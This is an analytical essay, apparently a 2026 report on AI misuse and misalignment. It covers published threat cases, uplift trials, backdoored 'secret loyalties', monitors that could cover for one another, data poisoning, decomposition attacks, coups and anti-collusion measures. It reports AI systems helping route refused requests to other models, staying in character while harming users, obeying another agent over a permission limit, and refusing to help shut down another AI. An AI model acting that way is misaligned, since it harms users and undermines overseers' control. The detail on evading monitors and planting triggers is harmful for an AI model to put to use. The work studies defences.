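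Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who had a working attack on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. After examining the attack, Google believed it had been developed with AI, the first time it had concluded this about a zero-day attack. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented that. The attack could get past the second step of a login, but only for someone who already had a valid password.

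In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* said that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. That claim was harder to maintain by the following summer, after one automated search by the Chinese-speaking group produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, work that would once have required scarce specialists. The kinds of attack are still familiar, but far more people can now carry them out.

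### Surveillance, fraud and propaganda

Some of the worst misuse involves no hacking. Someone in Mali, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can produce a file on any phone number without a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on models inside Mali that the company cannot access.

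Claude refused some requests of this kind and granted others that served the same purpose. It refused to write explicit profiles or propaganda for two units linked to Iran's security forces, but it helped them build much of their surveillance software. One organisation involved claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

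Fraud can be hard to recognise from inside a conversation. Over two weeks in April 2026, a dating-app studio based in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters, which talked to at least 25,000 people who had been told that the service was fully human. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including harm to people who were seriously ill or distressed, but stayed in character. Safety training failed in those cases, because the model had the evidence it needed.

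Propaganda has been less effective. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably run from China, whose posts mostly got little or no response. A Russian campaign built around a fake research institute was much more elaborate, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says it seems to have reached fairly small audiences. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that AI had not given propagandists a breakthrough.

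Two campaigns disclosed in October 2026 were more successful. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated their impact 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, the first time it had reported campaigns it considered high-impact. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian one ran a fake think tank whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know who they were working for. But the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The Russian campaign's success is therefore weak evidence that AI makes propaganda more persuasive.

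### Five biology cases

Anthropic's biological cases are much harder to judge. The people involved were working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them meant harm. Their research could lead to vaccines and medicines, but some of it could also help someone make a weapon.

In May 2026, a filter blocked a grant application for work that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer then set it up to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had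 described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

In another case, the filters worked better. A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on bird flu in mammals, but could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judges that this help was limited and mainly clerical. But one of its stronger models, Claude Opus 5, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker, although the same knowledge could help someone make it stronger.

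The remaining two researchers worked on new venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes. Anthropic's filters hardly interfered because the company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. The company now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to approved users.

Even approval has limits, because some users may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in that position could honestly answer every question about a project's purpose and still mislead the company.

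A search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic's cases are evidence that state-backed laboratories want to use models like Claude and are prepared to get around restrictions to do so. Anthropic says the cases do not show that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

### What the published cases leave out

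AI companies can publish only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. These cases are therefore a good guide to what attackers can do, but not to how often they do it.

Counting published cases would not reveal a trend either. Suppose a company reports 20 operations one year and 40 the next. Misuse may have doubled, or there may have been 100 operations each year and the company caught a fifth of them in the first year and two-fifths in the second.

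Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI cannot tell from its own records whether another model agreed to help.

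The largest gap in the evidence is open-weight models, because nobody counts how often people misuse a model on their own computers. Attackers who care most about secrecy have good reason to run models themselves. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run themselves. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI catches using ChatGPT may therefore be the less careful ones.

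Investigators can fill some of this gap by examining the attack itself instead of the attacker's AI account. Google inferred that the criminals with the zero-day had used an AI model because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented score for the flaw's severity. It did not think they had used its own Gemini models. This method also works for open-weight models, but an attacker who tidied up the code would be much harder to identify.

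The selection could also make AI look more dangerous than it is. Striking cases attract attention, and companies that sell AI for cyber defence benefit if people worry about AI attacks. Published cases rarely show what the attackers could have achieved without AI. ShinyHunters, for example, was already known for large data thefts.

### How much does AI help novices in biology?

Trials with a control group can measure uplift more directly. The strongest laboratory evidence is from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

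People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The result is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is weaker evidence about a small group with months to practise.

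AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices long biology problems, some with a 13-hour limit. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9. They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed the comparison. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

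Anthropic found a similar gap in planning when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In a small trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and Anthropic gave one group a version of the model without its usual safeguards. That group's plans scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people using only the internet. But the laboratory trial suggests that someone with a good plan would still be far from having a weapon.

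The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is cautious for much the same reasons. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They also say it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials and equipment, still hold people back.

### Does AI make people better hackers?

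In an early trial by Meta, described in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), Wan and colleagues asked 31 security experts and 31 novices to attempt one simulated cyberattack with only the internet and a similar one with the Llama 3 405B model as well. Neither group did significantly better with the model, although one would expect AI to help more with hacking, which has fewer physical obstacles.

That trial is weak evidence about 2026. Llama 3 mostly gave advice, whereas newer agents can carry out an attack themselves. Each participant also served as their own control, so practice on the first attack could have affected the second. The 2026 cases have no control groups, but they include students running a search for zero-days and one activist breaking into several organisations. These cases and the tests in which open-weight models completed long simulated attacks make substantial uplift in hacking likely,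 although nobody can reliably quantify it.

It is less clear whether this uplift helps attackers more than defenders, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question open. Among defenders, Google uses AI agents to find and repair software flaws, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign. Attackers may have the advantage in the short run because they need only one unrepaired flaw.

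### Nielsen's argument that alignment is not enough

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, considers a future superintelligence that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task and can act in the physical world. He thinks the basic danger is the power it would give to whoever used it, even if the AI had no harmful aims of its own. He argues that it is a mistake to focus on a system escaping human control, which many people associate with AI catastrophe.

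His argument starts from the idea that deep knowledge is dual-use. Quantum mechanics led to modern medicine and electronics but also to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had only the benefits. An AI very good at discovering useful facts about biology would also be good at discovering dangerous ones.

A developer could train such an AI to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects this protection to be unstable. One model's refusal would do little to stop a murderous cult if the cult could get another model that agreed to help. Armies, open-source groups and governments would disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous to share, and the methods that make one model safe could help somebody build a less restricted one. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an open model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology cost only a few hundred dollars.

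The final step is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that a small group could make and that could kill most of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such a technology can be discovered. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody yet knows of one, but he worries that AI could find in a few years what people might have found only after centuries, or never.

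The evidence supports some of these steps better than others. When one model refuses a request, attackers do switch to another that doesn't, as the biology platform did automatically. But no existing system has the abilities Nielsen assumes, and current cases cannot show whether a recipe for ruin exists. His argument establishes that aligning individual AIs would not be enough in a vulnerable world, but it doesn't show how likely we are to live in one.

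### Are there enough people who want a catastrophe?

An obvious reply is that very few people want to kill millions. A simple calculation shows when that is reassuring. Let N be the number of people with the skills for a catastrophic attack, w the share of them who try in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is:

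1 − (1 − ws)ᴺᵀ

Suppose AI gives 10 million people the necessary skills, one in 10 million of them makes an attempt each year, and 1% of attempts succeed. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on them.

| Change | Chance of a catastrophe in 30 years |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Only 10,000 people have the skills | 0.03% |
| 100 million people have the skills | 95% |
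| One in 100 million tries each year | 3% |
| Only 0.1% of attempts succeed | 3% |
| 10% of attempts succeed | 95% |

The rarity of people who want to cause a catastrophe is reassuring only while few people have the skills to do it. If AI gives those skills to a thousand times as many people, the expected number of attempts also rises a thousandfold. A single success would be a catastrophe, so a low success rate offers limited comfort if attempts are frequent.

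The calculation leaves out the connection between skill and motive. Nielsen acknowledges that people who want to end the world are often mentally ill and not very competent. That has protected everyone else so far, and it means that fewer people are both able and willing than the formula assumes. But it also means that AI could do more harm by giving these people the skills they lack than by slightly improving the skills of people who are already capable.

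Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known exception. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about an apocalypse. The cult's attacks killed dozens of people. Nielsen cites the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million.

This case offers evidence for both sides. It shows that people with money, scientific training and the wish to kill on an enormous scale exist, but also that they can be far from succeeding even with a dangerous substance in hand. To close that gap, AI would have to help with production and delivery as well as knowledge, and the laboratory trial found little sign of such help from the models of 2025.

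The people in the 2026 threat reports mostly wanted secrets, money or control over others. None of these aims requires mass death, and spies and extortionists generally need their victims' societies to keep working. Nielsen replies that the desire to dominate others is common and could drive states or companies to develop ever more dangerous technologies. This is a reasonable concern because some of the researchers in the biology cases worked on state programmes, though there is no evidence that they were developing weapons.

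### Would institutions and defenders respond in time?

Nielsen thinks the best objection to his own argument is that society has many other defences. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and police can watch dangerous groups. Defenders will have advanced AI too. People have usually dealt with the risks of a new technology as they appeared, and thousands of inventions have turned out well that way.

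He expects this approach to work for a while, then fail if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt. Experts can also be badly wrong about what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, who advised President Truman and had taught physics and chemistry, was certain the atomic bomb would never go off.

One of Nielsen's own examples, mirror bacteria, is more encouraging. These would be artificial organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them. Researchers who had been working towards them publicly abandoned the work once they understood the danger, before anybody had been harmed. That was possible because the field was small and its members were willing to stop. Preventing harm would be much harder if an AI gave the same ability to people who wanted to continue.

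How well defenders can use AI also differs by field. A company can send out a software fix within hours, although many users take far longer to install it. Biological defence is slower: the first widely used Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval, and manufacturing and distributing them took longer still. AI might speed up vaccine design, but testing a vaccine, making it and giving it to billions of people would still take time, so an attacker who released a fast-spreading disease would have a long head start.

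Hacking is a poor guide to catastrophic risk in biology. It can overstate how much AI helps attackers, since AI has probably helped hackers more than people in laboratories. But it can also understate the possible harm, because organisations usually recover from data theft, whereas a single successful biological attack could be irreversible.

### Can developers stop sophisticated users?

Eric Rescorla, an internet security specialist, concludes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. He considers safeguards modestly effective when a company runs the model itself. But users can ask for anything in any words, and a model may answer the same request differently each time, so nobody can test every case. Researchers keep finding new ways past the defences, and he thinks developers are unlikely to stop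 this soon.

Open-weight models make Rescorla's case much stronger, because users can avoid the developer's filters and undo the safety training. Ready-made versions without restrictions are already widely available. A model that seems safe at release may also become unsafe later, if someone finds a better way to alter it. Rescorla thinks safeguards on closed models can at most force well-funded attackers to supply their own computing and accept slightly weaker results. He therefore wants policy to focus on limiting the damage from misuse.

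Much of the 2026 evidence supports him. Banned users came back with new identities, and others used stolen keys. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign to copy Claude's abilities used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and reached almost 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, but Alibaba had already used some of the results to help train its Qwen models.

The same evidence shows that safeguards can keep even determined people away from the newest abilities for a time. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying. That could be partly because fewer people had access to some of them, or because the company missed some misuse. In a clearer example, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic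 had not yet released, but never reached it.

Rescorla is therefore right about abilities that open models already have, but his conclusion is too strong if "prevent" includes delaying access to new abilities. A delay of a few months gives defenders time to fix security flaws in a browser, but they cannot stockpile a vaccine against a virus that nobody has identified.

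## Can the two failures happen together?

A malicious person could get past safeguards with the help of AI systems that fail to check one another. The AIs would not need a harmful aim of their own, because the person would supply it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks cases like this make it unhelpful to treat misuse and misalignment as separate dangers.

### Ngo's argument against separating them

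Ngo makes this case in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a deliberately provocative talk based on research he did at OpenAI. He says nearly everyone who works on AI risk distinguishes misuse from misalignment, which made sense when AIs were tools. As AIs become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something by itself. The first step would differ from a case of misalignment, but after that the AI may behave much as a misaligned one would.

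On the technical side, he argues that researchers who try to prevent one danger also do much of the work needed to prevent the other.

| Against a misaligned AI | Against a malicious person |
|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI does | Monitor what users do with the AI |
| Find a model that behaves well until some input makes it change course | Find a model that somebody has tampered with so that some input makes it change course |
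| Stop one AI from sending another a message that makes it misbehave | Stop a person from sending such a message (a jailbreak) |
| Stop an AI from seizing power | Stop a small group of people from seizing power |

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits the third row well. One agent stopped because it lacked permission, then continued after another agent told it to, much as if a person had jailbroken it.

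On governance, Ngo argues that the right policy often depends more on how powerful the wrongdoers are than on whether they are human. If terrorists are the main biological threat, restricting open-weight models looks sensible. If the threat is a state's weapons programme, the state will have capable AI anyway, and open models might mainly help defenders. Similarly, a misaligned AI on one server is a very different problem from one deployed throughout an army. Ngo therefore proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of people and AIs trying to gain power illegitimately. He thinks policymakers can usually oppose such a group without knowing who is in charge of it.

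Grace had raised similar doubts in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020). She describes an AI that gives some people what they want by using up future or distant resources they don't care about. It is hard to call that misuse if nobody wanted the harm, or misalignment if the AI did what those people asked.

### What the distinction is still good for

Ngo is persuasive about detection, but less so about what to do before and after an attack. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* compares harmful goals that somebody puts into a model with those that arise by accident in training. The threat of punishment may stop a person from tampering with a model, because they have a career, money and freedom to lose, but it can't prevent harmful goals from arising by accident.

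Tampering and accidental goals also leave different evidence. Somebody who tampers with a model has to go through systems the company controls, and may leave traces in logs, data or the history of changes. In one experiment, auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had produced it. If a goal arose by accident, there is no intruder to trace. But an attacker, unlike a training process, can study the company's tests and prepare for them.

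Different people are also likely to be liable for the two failures. A court can punish a person who meant to cause harm. If nobody did, victims would usually have to show that the company built or ran the system carelessly. Cases that combine both failures could be the hardest to settle, since the company could blame the user and the user could claim that the agents went beyond their instructions.

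Who is in charge of a coalition may not matter while staff are trying to stop it, but it matters a good deal afterwards. If staff trace a hidden goal to one employee, they can remove that person and retrain the model, but if the goal arose by accident, retraining the model in the same way may bring it back.

### One person directing many agents

In the simplest combination, a person divides a harmful job among separate agents, without tampering with any model, and then puts the results together. No agent sees the others' instructions, so each could truthfully report that its own task looked harmless. A monitor that checks one task at a time would not flag any of them.

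This has already happened outside the laboratory, most clearly in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting such misuse, attributes it to safeguards that keep no memory between sessions. No single agent receives the complete plan, so the paper instead examines the capabilities a user builds up over many sessions.

Remembering each account's past requests helps detect a plan split into parts, but it stops helping when the requests come from different accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, a plan has three parts, and 1% of harmless users ask for each part for their own reasons. If those requests are independent, only about 10 harmless accounts will ask for all three, and staff could review every one. But if someone requests each part from a different account, each of those accounts will look like about 100,000 harmless ones.

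*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) analyses that harder case, assuming the defender can use every available clue to link accounts, such as timing and similar wording, but doesn't know who will combine the answers. If harmless requests come from familiar groups of accounts and attacks come from new ones, the defender can block most attacks with little harm to other users. But stronger protection necessarily blocks more innocent people if harmless requests also come from new groups that look the same. This suggests that a company with long-standing business customers can defend itself with less harm to innocent users than a company whose chatbot gains new users every minute.

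An agent that noticed something odd could make matters worse by leaving it for another agent to raise. The teams in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments tended to do this with safety problems.

Safety training and message filters offer little protection here, but identity checks and monitoring of whole accounts still help. So do the victim's own defences, because they face the assembled attack. Coordination is also a weak point for the attacker. If one of the company's own agents coordinates the attack, that agent or its monitor may see enough to recognise the plan.

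### A hidden loyalty that the monitors share

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person or organisation, called the principal, without the knowledge of the people who use or check it. The loyalty may be narrow, so that the model takes one fixed action in one situation, or broad, so that it looks for ways to help its principal in every situation.

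Suppose a senior employee makes a company's best model broadly loyal to him. The company then runs thousands of copies, some to write code, some to review it and some to act as monitors. One copy weakens a security rule in a way that would help the employee. The reviewing copy approves the change, and the monitoring copy raises no alarm. Human reviewers look mainly at what the monitors flag, so they never see the change.

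This has the same effect as collusion, but the copies don't have to exchange messages or trust one another, because they already share an aim. In the reporting model, the chance that no copy reports an action that serves the employee would be close to 100%, however many copies the company added as monitors. The risk of a loss if caught would hardly deter a copy either, because its aim is to serve the employee rather than itself.

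Companies already depend heavily on such monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. Those 50 are at most about one in a million of all the records. Checking the same number of records at random would not make up for a disloyal monitor. If one record in a million served the hidden aim, 50 random checks a week would find one about every 380 years on average.

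Pistillo and colleagues also warn that misaligned agents could pass on their misalignment when they help train their successors. A loyalty might spread the same way. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they increasingly rely on evidence that AIs have gathered and summarised.

### Could auditors find the loyalty?

To test this, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. The models encouraged users to act on their extreme views when doing so would help the politician, and otherwise behaved as ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that weren't.

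Auditors who could only talk to the models did not detect their loyalty to a politician unless they knew which politician to ask about. Even knowing the situation that triggered the loyalty did not help. Once the auditors knew the name, 10–17% of answers to direct questions revealed the loyalty. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though it became less precise as the share fell.

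Even a 10% detection rate is useful, because the list of people somebody might want a model to serve is fairly short. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that auditors can try each name in turn, which they can't do for every strange goal that might arise by accident. If each question about the right person has an independent 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 questions have a 96% chance, so an auditor with 100 names could ask 30 questions about each, or 3,000 in total. However, in models whose planted examples had been mixed with more ordinary data, direct questions worked at most once in 30 tries, and a competent attacker would prepare the model for obvious questions.

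Monitors are also vulnerable. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden weakness in a safety filter. The weakness affected the filter's ordinary performance so little that attack tests could miss it. These experiments studied a loyal model and a corrupted filter separately, so they do not test the argument that loyal agents and loyal monitors would reliably cover for one another.

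The closest real case is Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, Musk's company xAI, said this was unintended and came from information the model had about who made it. The case shows that a released model can favour one person without its users knowing, although if xAI's explanation is correct, this was not a secret loyalty in the strict sense.

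Several layers would still work against a hidden loyalty. A company can require more than one person to approve changes to training, keep logs that no executive can alter, and check the data. It can also use another company's model as a monitor. Using a different company's model did little against shared mistakes in the experiments on AI judges, but it should help much more here, because an insider at one company has no obvious way to plant the same loyalty in another company's model. The protection would be weaker if one company had trained its model on the other's answers, since traits can pass between models that way.

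### Would anyone use this to seize power?

Researchers who study secret loyalties worry particularly about coups. Someone trying to seize power normally needs soldiers and officials to obey, and any of them might refuse or warn others. AIs loyal to one person could do the same work without that risk.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He called the number "very made up", so it mostly shows that he takes the danger seriously. He gave about the same figure for a takeover by AI. His reasoning assumes that very few companies will build superintelligent AI, that their chief executives will face few effective checks, and that many of them will want somewhat more influence. He is less sure that a leader would go as far as making AI systems secretly loyal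 to them, or that it would work. To illustrate, he gave two uncertain steps a 40% chance each, which multiplies to 16%, and then wondered whether to add the separate risk of a coup by a head of government.

Davidson also described obstacles. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of one chatbot, and the loyal AI would have to build its principal's control into all of them while military staff and contractors looked for flaws. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that leaders who feared misalignment would hesitate to spread their AI so widely. Davidson agreed that this offered some hope, but expects companies to deploy their AIs everywhere anyway.

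A plotter also has to align his AI, which honest developers cannot yet do reliably. He might hand power to an AI he thinks is loyal, then discover that it has some other aim. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that this risk would not deter everyone, since some people might accept a 90% risk of losing control to AI for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

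It also matters who audits the models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, observes that the US executive branch has good reason to look for models loyal to a company or a foreign state, but not for models loyal to itself. Another objection is that research on secret loyalties could teach people how to create them. One of the researchers behind the agenda accepted this point and suggested studying test models without publishing how to make them.

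### Something planted where many agents will find it

Anderson's warning about a single shared file that makes every agent misbehave also applies to deliberate attacks. An outsider could plant such a file without access to any of the agents. Its text might also reach a model earlier, in its training data.

Something like the training version has happened. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's refusals. He acted alone, and the result was a weaker safeguard rather than many agents acting on his behalf. For agents already at work, the evidence comes from the laboratory, where Khullar and colleagues' monitor sometimes approved code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in a project's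 files. The possibility that an outsider could turn all of a company's agents at once is still only theoretical.

Larger models are not obviously harder to corrupt. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 planted documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden trigger, although even the largest of those models was small by current standards. Banerjee and Aarne also imagine foreign spies in 2028 corrupting a popular coding agent so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. Nobody notices for nine months, and by then the victims cannot tell which of their code is safe. In this scenario the spies also break into the AI company, so better security there might have stopped them.

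When agents can fail together, the danger is greater than their average failure rate indicates. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they fail independently, staff deal with about one case a day. If instead a shared file has a 0.1% chance each day of making them all misbehave, the average is the same, but all 1,000 cases arrive at once, about once every three years. Staff who can investigate 20 cases a day would need 50 days to get through them.

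A sudden flood of alarms would at least be easy to notice. A central control that halts every agent would still work, as would containment and fixed rules such as a ban on sending data to unknown addresses, because fixed rules apply regardless of what any text says. In the worst case, the monitors have also read the file and raise no alarms.

### The bad principal problem

Perfect obedience would not prevent any of this if the person giving the orders were malicious. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the "bad principal problem", meaning that better alignment makes misuse more effective if the person or organisation an AI serves wants to misuse it. They mention an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to avoid harm. When a tester posed as an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested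 assassinating leaders in the field and named some.

A model trained to follow its developer's rules as well as its users' wishes can refuse a malicious user, but this training does not help if the developer is malicious. Guest and colleagues therefore propose remedies that lie mostly outside the model. They want governments to keep large computing clusters away from malicious groups, limit the release of the most powerful open models, punish misuse and make society harder to attack.

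In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that techniques without this effect are possible in principle. Like Guest and colleagues, they consider good governance essential.

An AI that could refuse even its owner might stop some coups, as soldiers have by refusing to fire on a crowd. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that companies might sell foreign governments models that would not help a leader seize total power. He expected this to be very complicated, because a ruler can build a surveillance state out of many narrow tasks.

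Refusal also relies on the AI's judgement of who is in the wrong, and someone could forge evidence to turn the AI against an honest owner. An AI that acts on its own sense of justice may resist legitimate correction, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it refused to help shut down another AI.

Reporting users to the authorities is riskier still, because even an accurate detector would mostly report innocent people. In a country that persecutes dissidents, correct reports could also do harm, because the police may be working for the bad principal.

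An AI monitor that reports another AI to the company's staff raises fewer of these worries. A mistaken report wastes some staff time and perhaps interrupts a job, and people still decide what to do. Developers can therefore train monitors to report other AIs freely without training them to inform on users. But these reports are little use if the person planning the coup runs the company.

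## What would make the safeguards less likely to fail together?

A new safeguard helps most if it still works when the existing ones fail. A developer that already has an AI monitor gains little from a second copy of it, however accurate, but might gain a lot from a crude rule that doesn't rely on an AI's judgement. Developers can therefore assess a proposed safeguard by asking what would make it fail, and whether the same thing would also disable the other layers.

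### What the fight against cartels can offer

Governments have long experience of stopping firms from colluding. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts governments' methods into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents. Most of the proposals are untested.

The most familiar method is punishment. In 2016 the European Commission fined truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for running a cartel. A developer can't fine an AI, but can lower its score in training, take away its tools or stop using it. A penalty works on a program that is still learning, even if the program doesn't understand the penalty, because training pushes it towards higher scores. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chica and colleagues penalised Q-learning programs for charging more than the market average. As the penalty grew,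 collusion fell almost to zero.

Threats are less reliable against a trained model in use. Its parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so a threat can influence it only if it believes the threat and cares about the outcome. Besides deterring crime, prison protects people by keeping offenders away from them, and this kind of protection works well for AI agents too. An agent that has lost its message channel can't use it to collude, even if it doesn't mind the loss.

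It can be hard to decide which AI to punish. Someone can easily erase an agent's record by copying it, altering it slightly or restarting it. Removing only the copy that colluded also achieves little, because the other copies would probably have done the same in its place.

Competition authorities also offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. MAN, one of the truck makers, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way. Banerjee has proposed a similar rule for pricing software. The rule guarantees the revenue of the first program to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate. In theory nobody ever has to pay out on the guarantee, because cutting first is safe for every program and prices fall at once.

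Rewards for informing on other AIs raise the problem of false accusations. Suppose a confirmed report earns an AI r, a rejected one costs it c, and a false report has a chance q of fooling the staff. A false report pays if:

qr > (1 − q)c

With r = 2 and c = 1, an AI gains by lying if it can fool staff more than a third of the time. If overseers raise the reward to 10 to tempt more conspirators, it gains by lying if it can fool staff more than one time in eleven. Large rewards are therefore safe only if staff are good at checking accusations, and checking is difficult when the evidence is an AI's own summary. Idowu and colleagues add that agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Rewards also wouldn't lead an agent to confess if it had learned to collude without any concept of collusion, because it wouldn't recognize that it had anything to confess.

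Even so, developers should give agents a direct way to contact staff. This would take little effort, and the agents in July seem to have lacked it. It would have to stay open even where the developer blocks other messages, since those blocks could otherwise stop agents from reporting.

Monitoring is in some ways easier with AI than with people. Executives who fix prices rarely keep records of it, but a developer can log every message and tool call between agents, then rerun a job with some messages removed to see whether the agents still coordinate. Fully auditing some jobs at random makes it harder for agents to behave well only when someone is checking. Even with complete records, a developer may not be able to tell whether two agents conspired or just reasoned alike. Agents might also hide messages inside ordinary text (steganography) or learn from past penalties what a monitor looks for.

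An AI that reads the agents' messages may share their blind spots. A statistical check on results, such as one for whether two agents approve each other's work unusually often, would add more protection because it doesn't require anyone to understand the messages.

Measures that make collusion difficult have a further advantage, since they don't require anyone to detect collusion or know what an AI wants. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a cartel member can undercut the others before they can retaliate. The European Commission also made container shipping companies stop announcing planned price rises, which had helped them coordinate. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest having agents make single decisions without seeing each other's choices, giving each agent different information, changing their pseudonyms and regularly adding new agents. Several of these measures match Drexler's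 conditions.

These restrictions also hinder legitimate teamwork, and agents may find channels that nobody planned, as they did in July. Scattering information among agents can also make monitoring more expensive.

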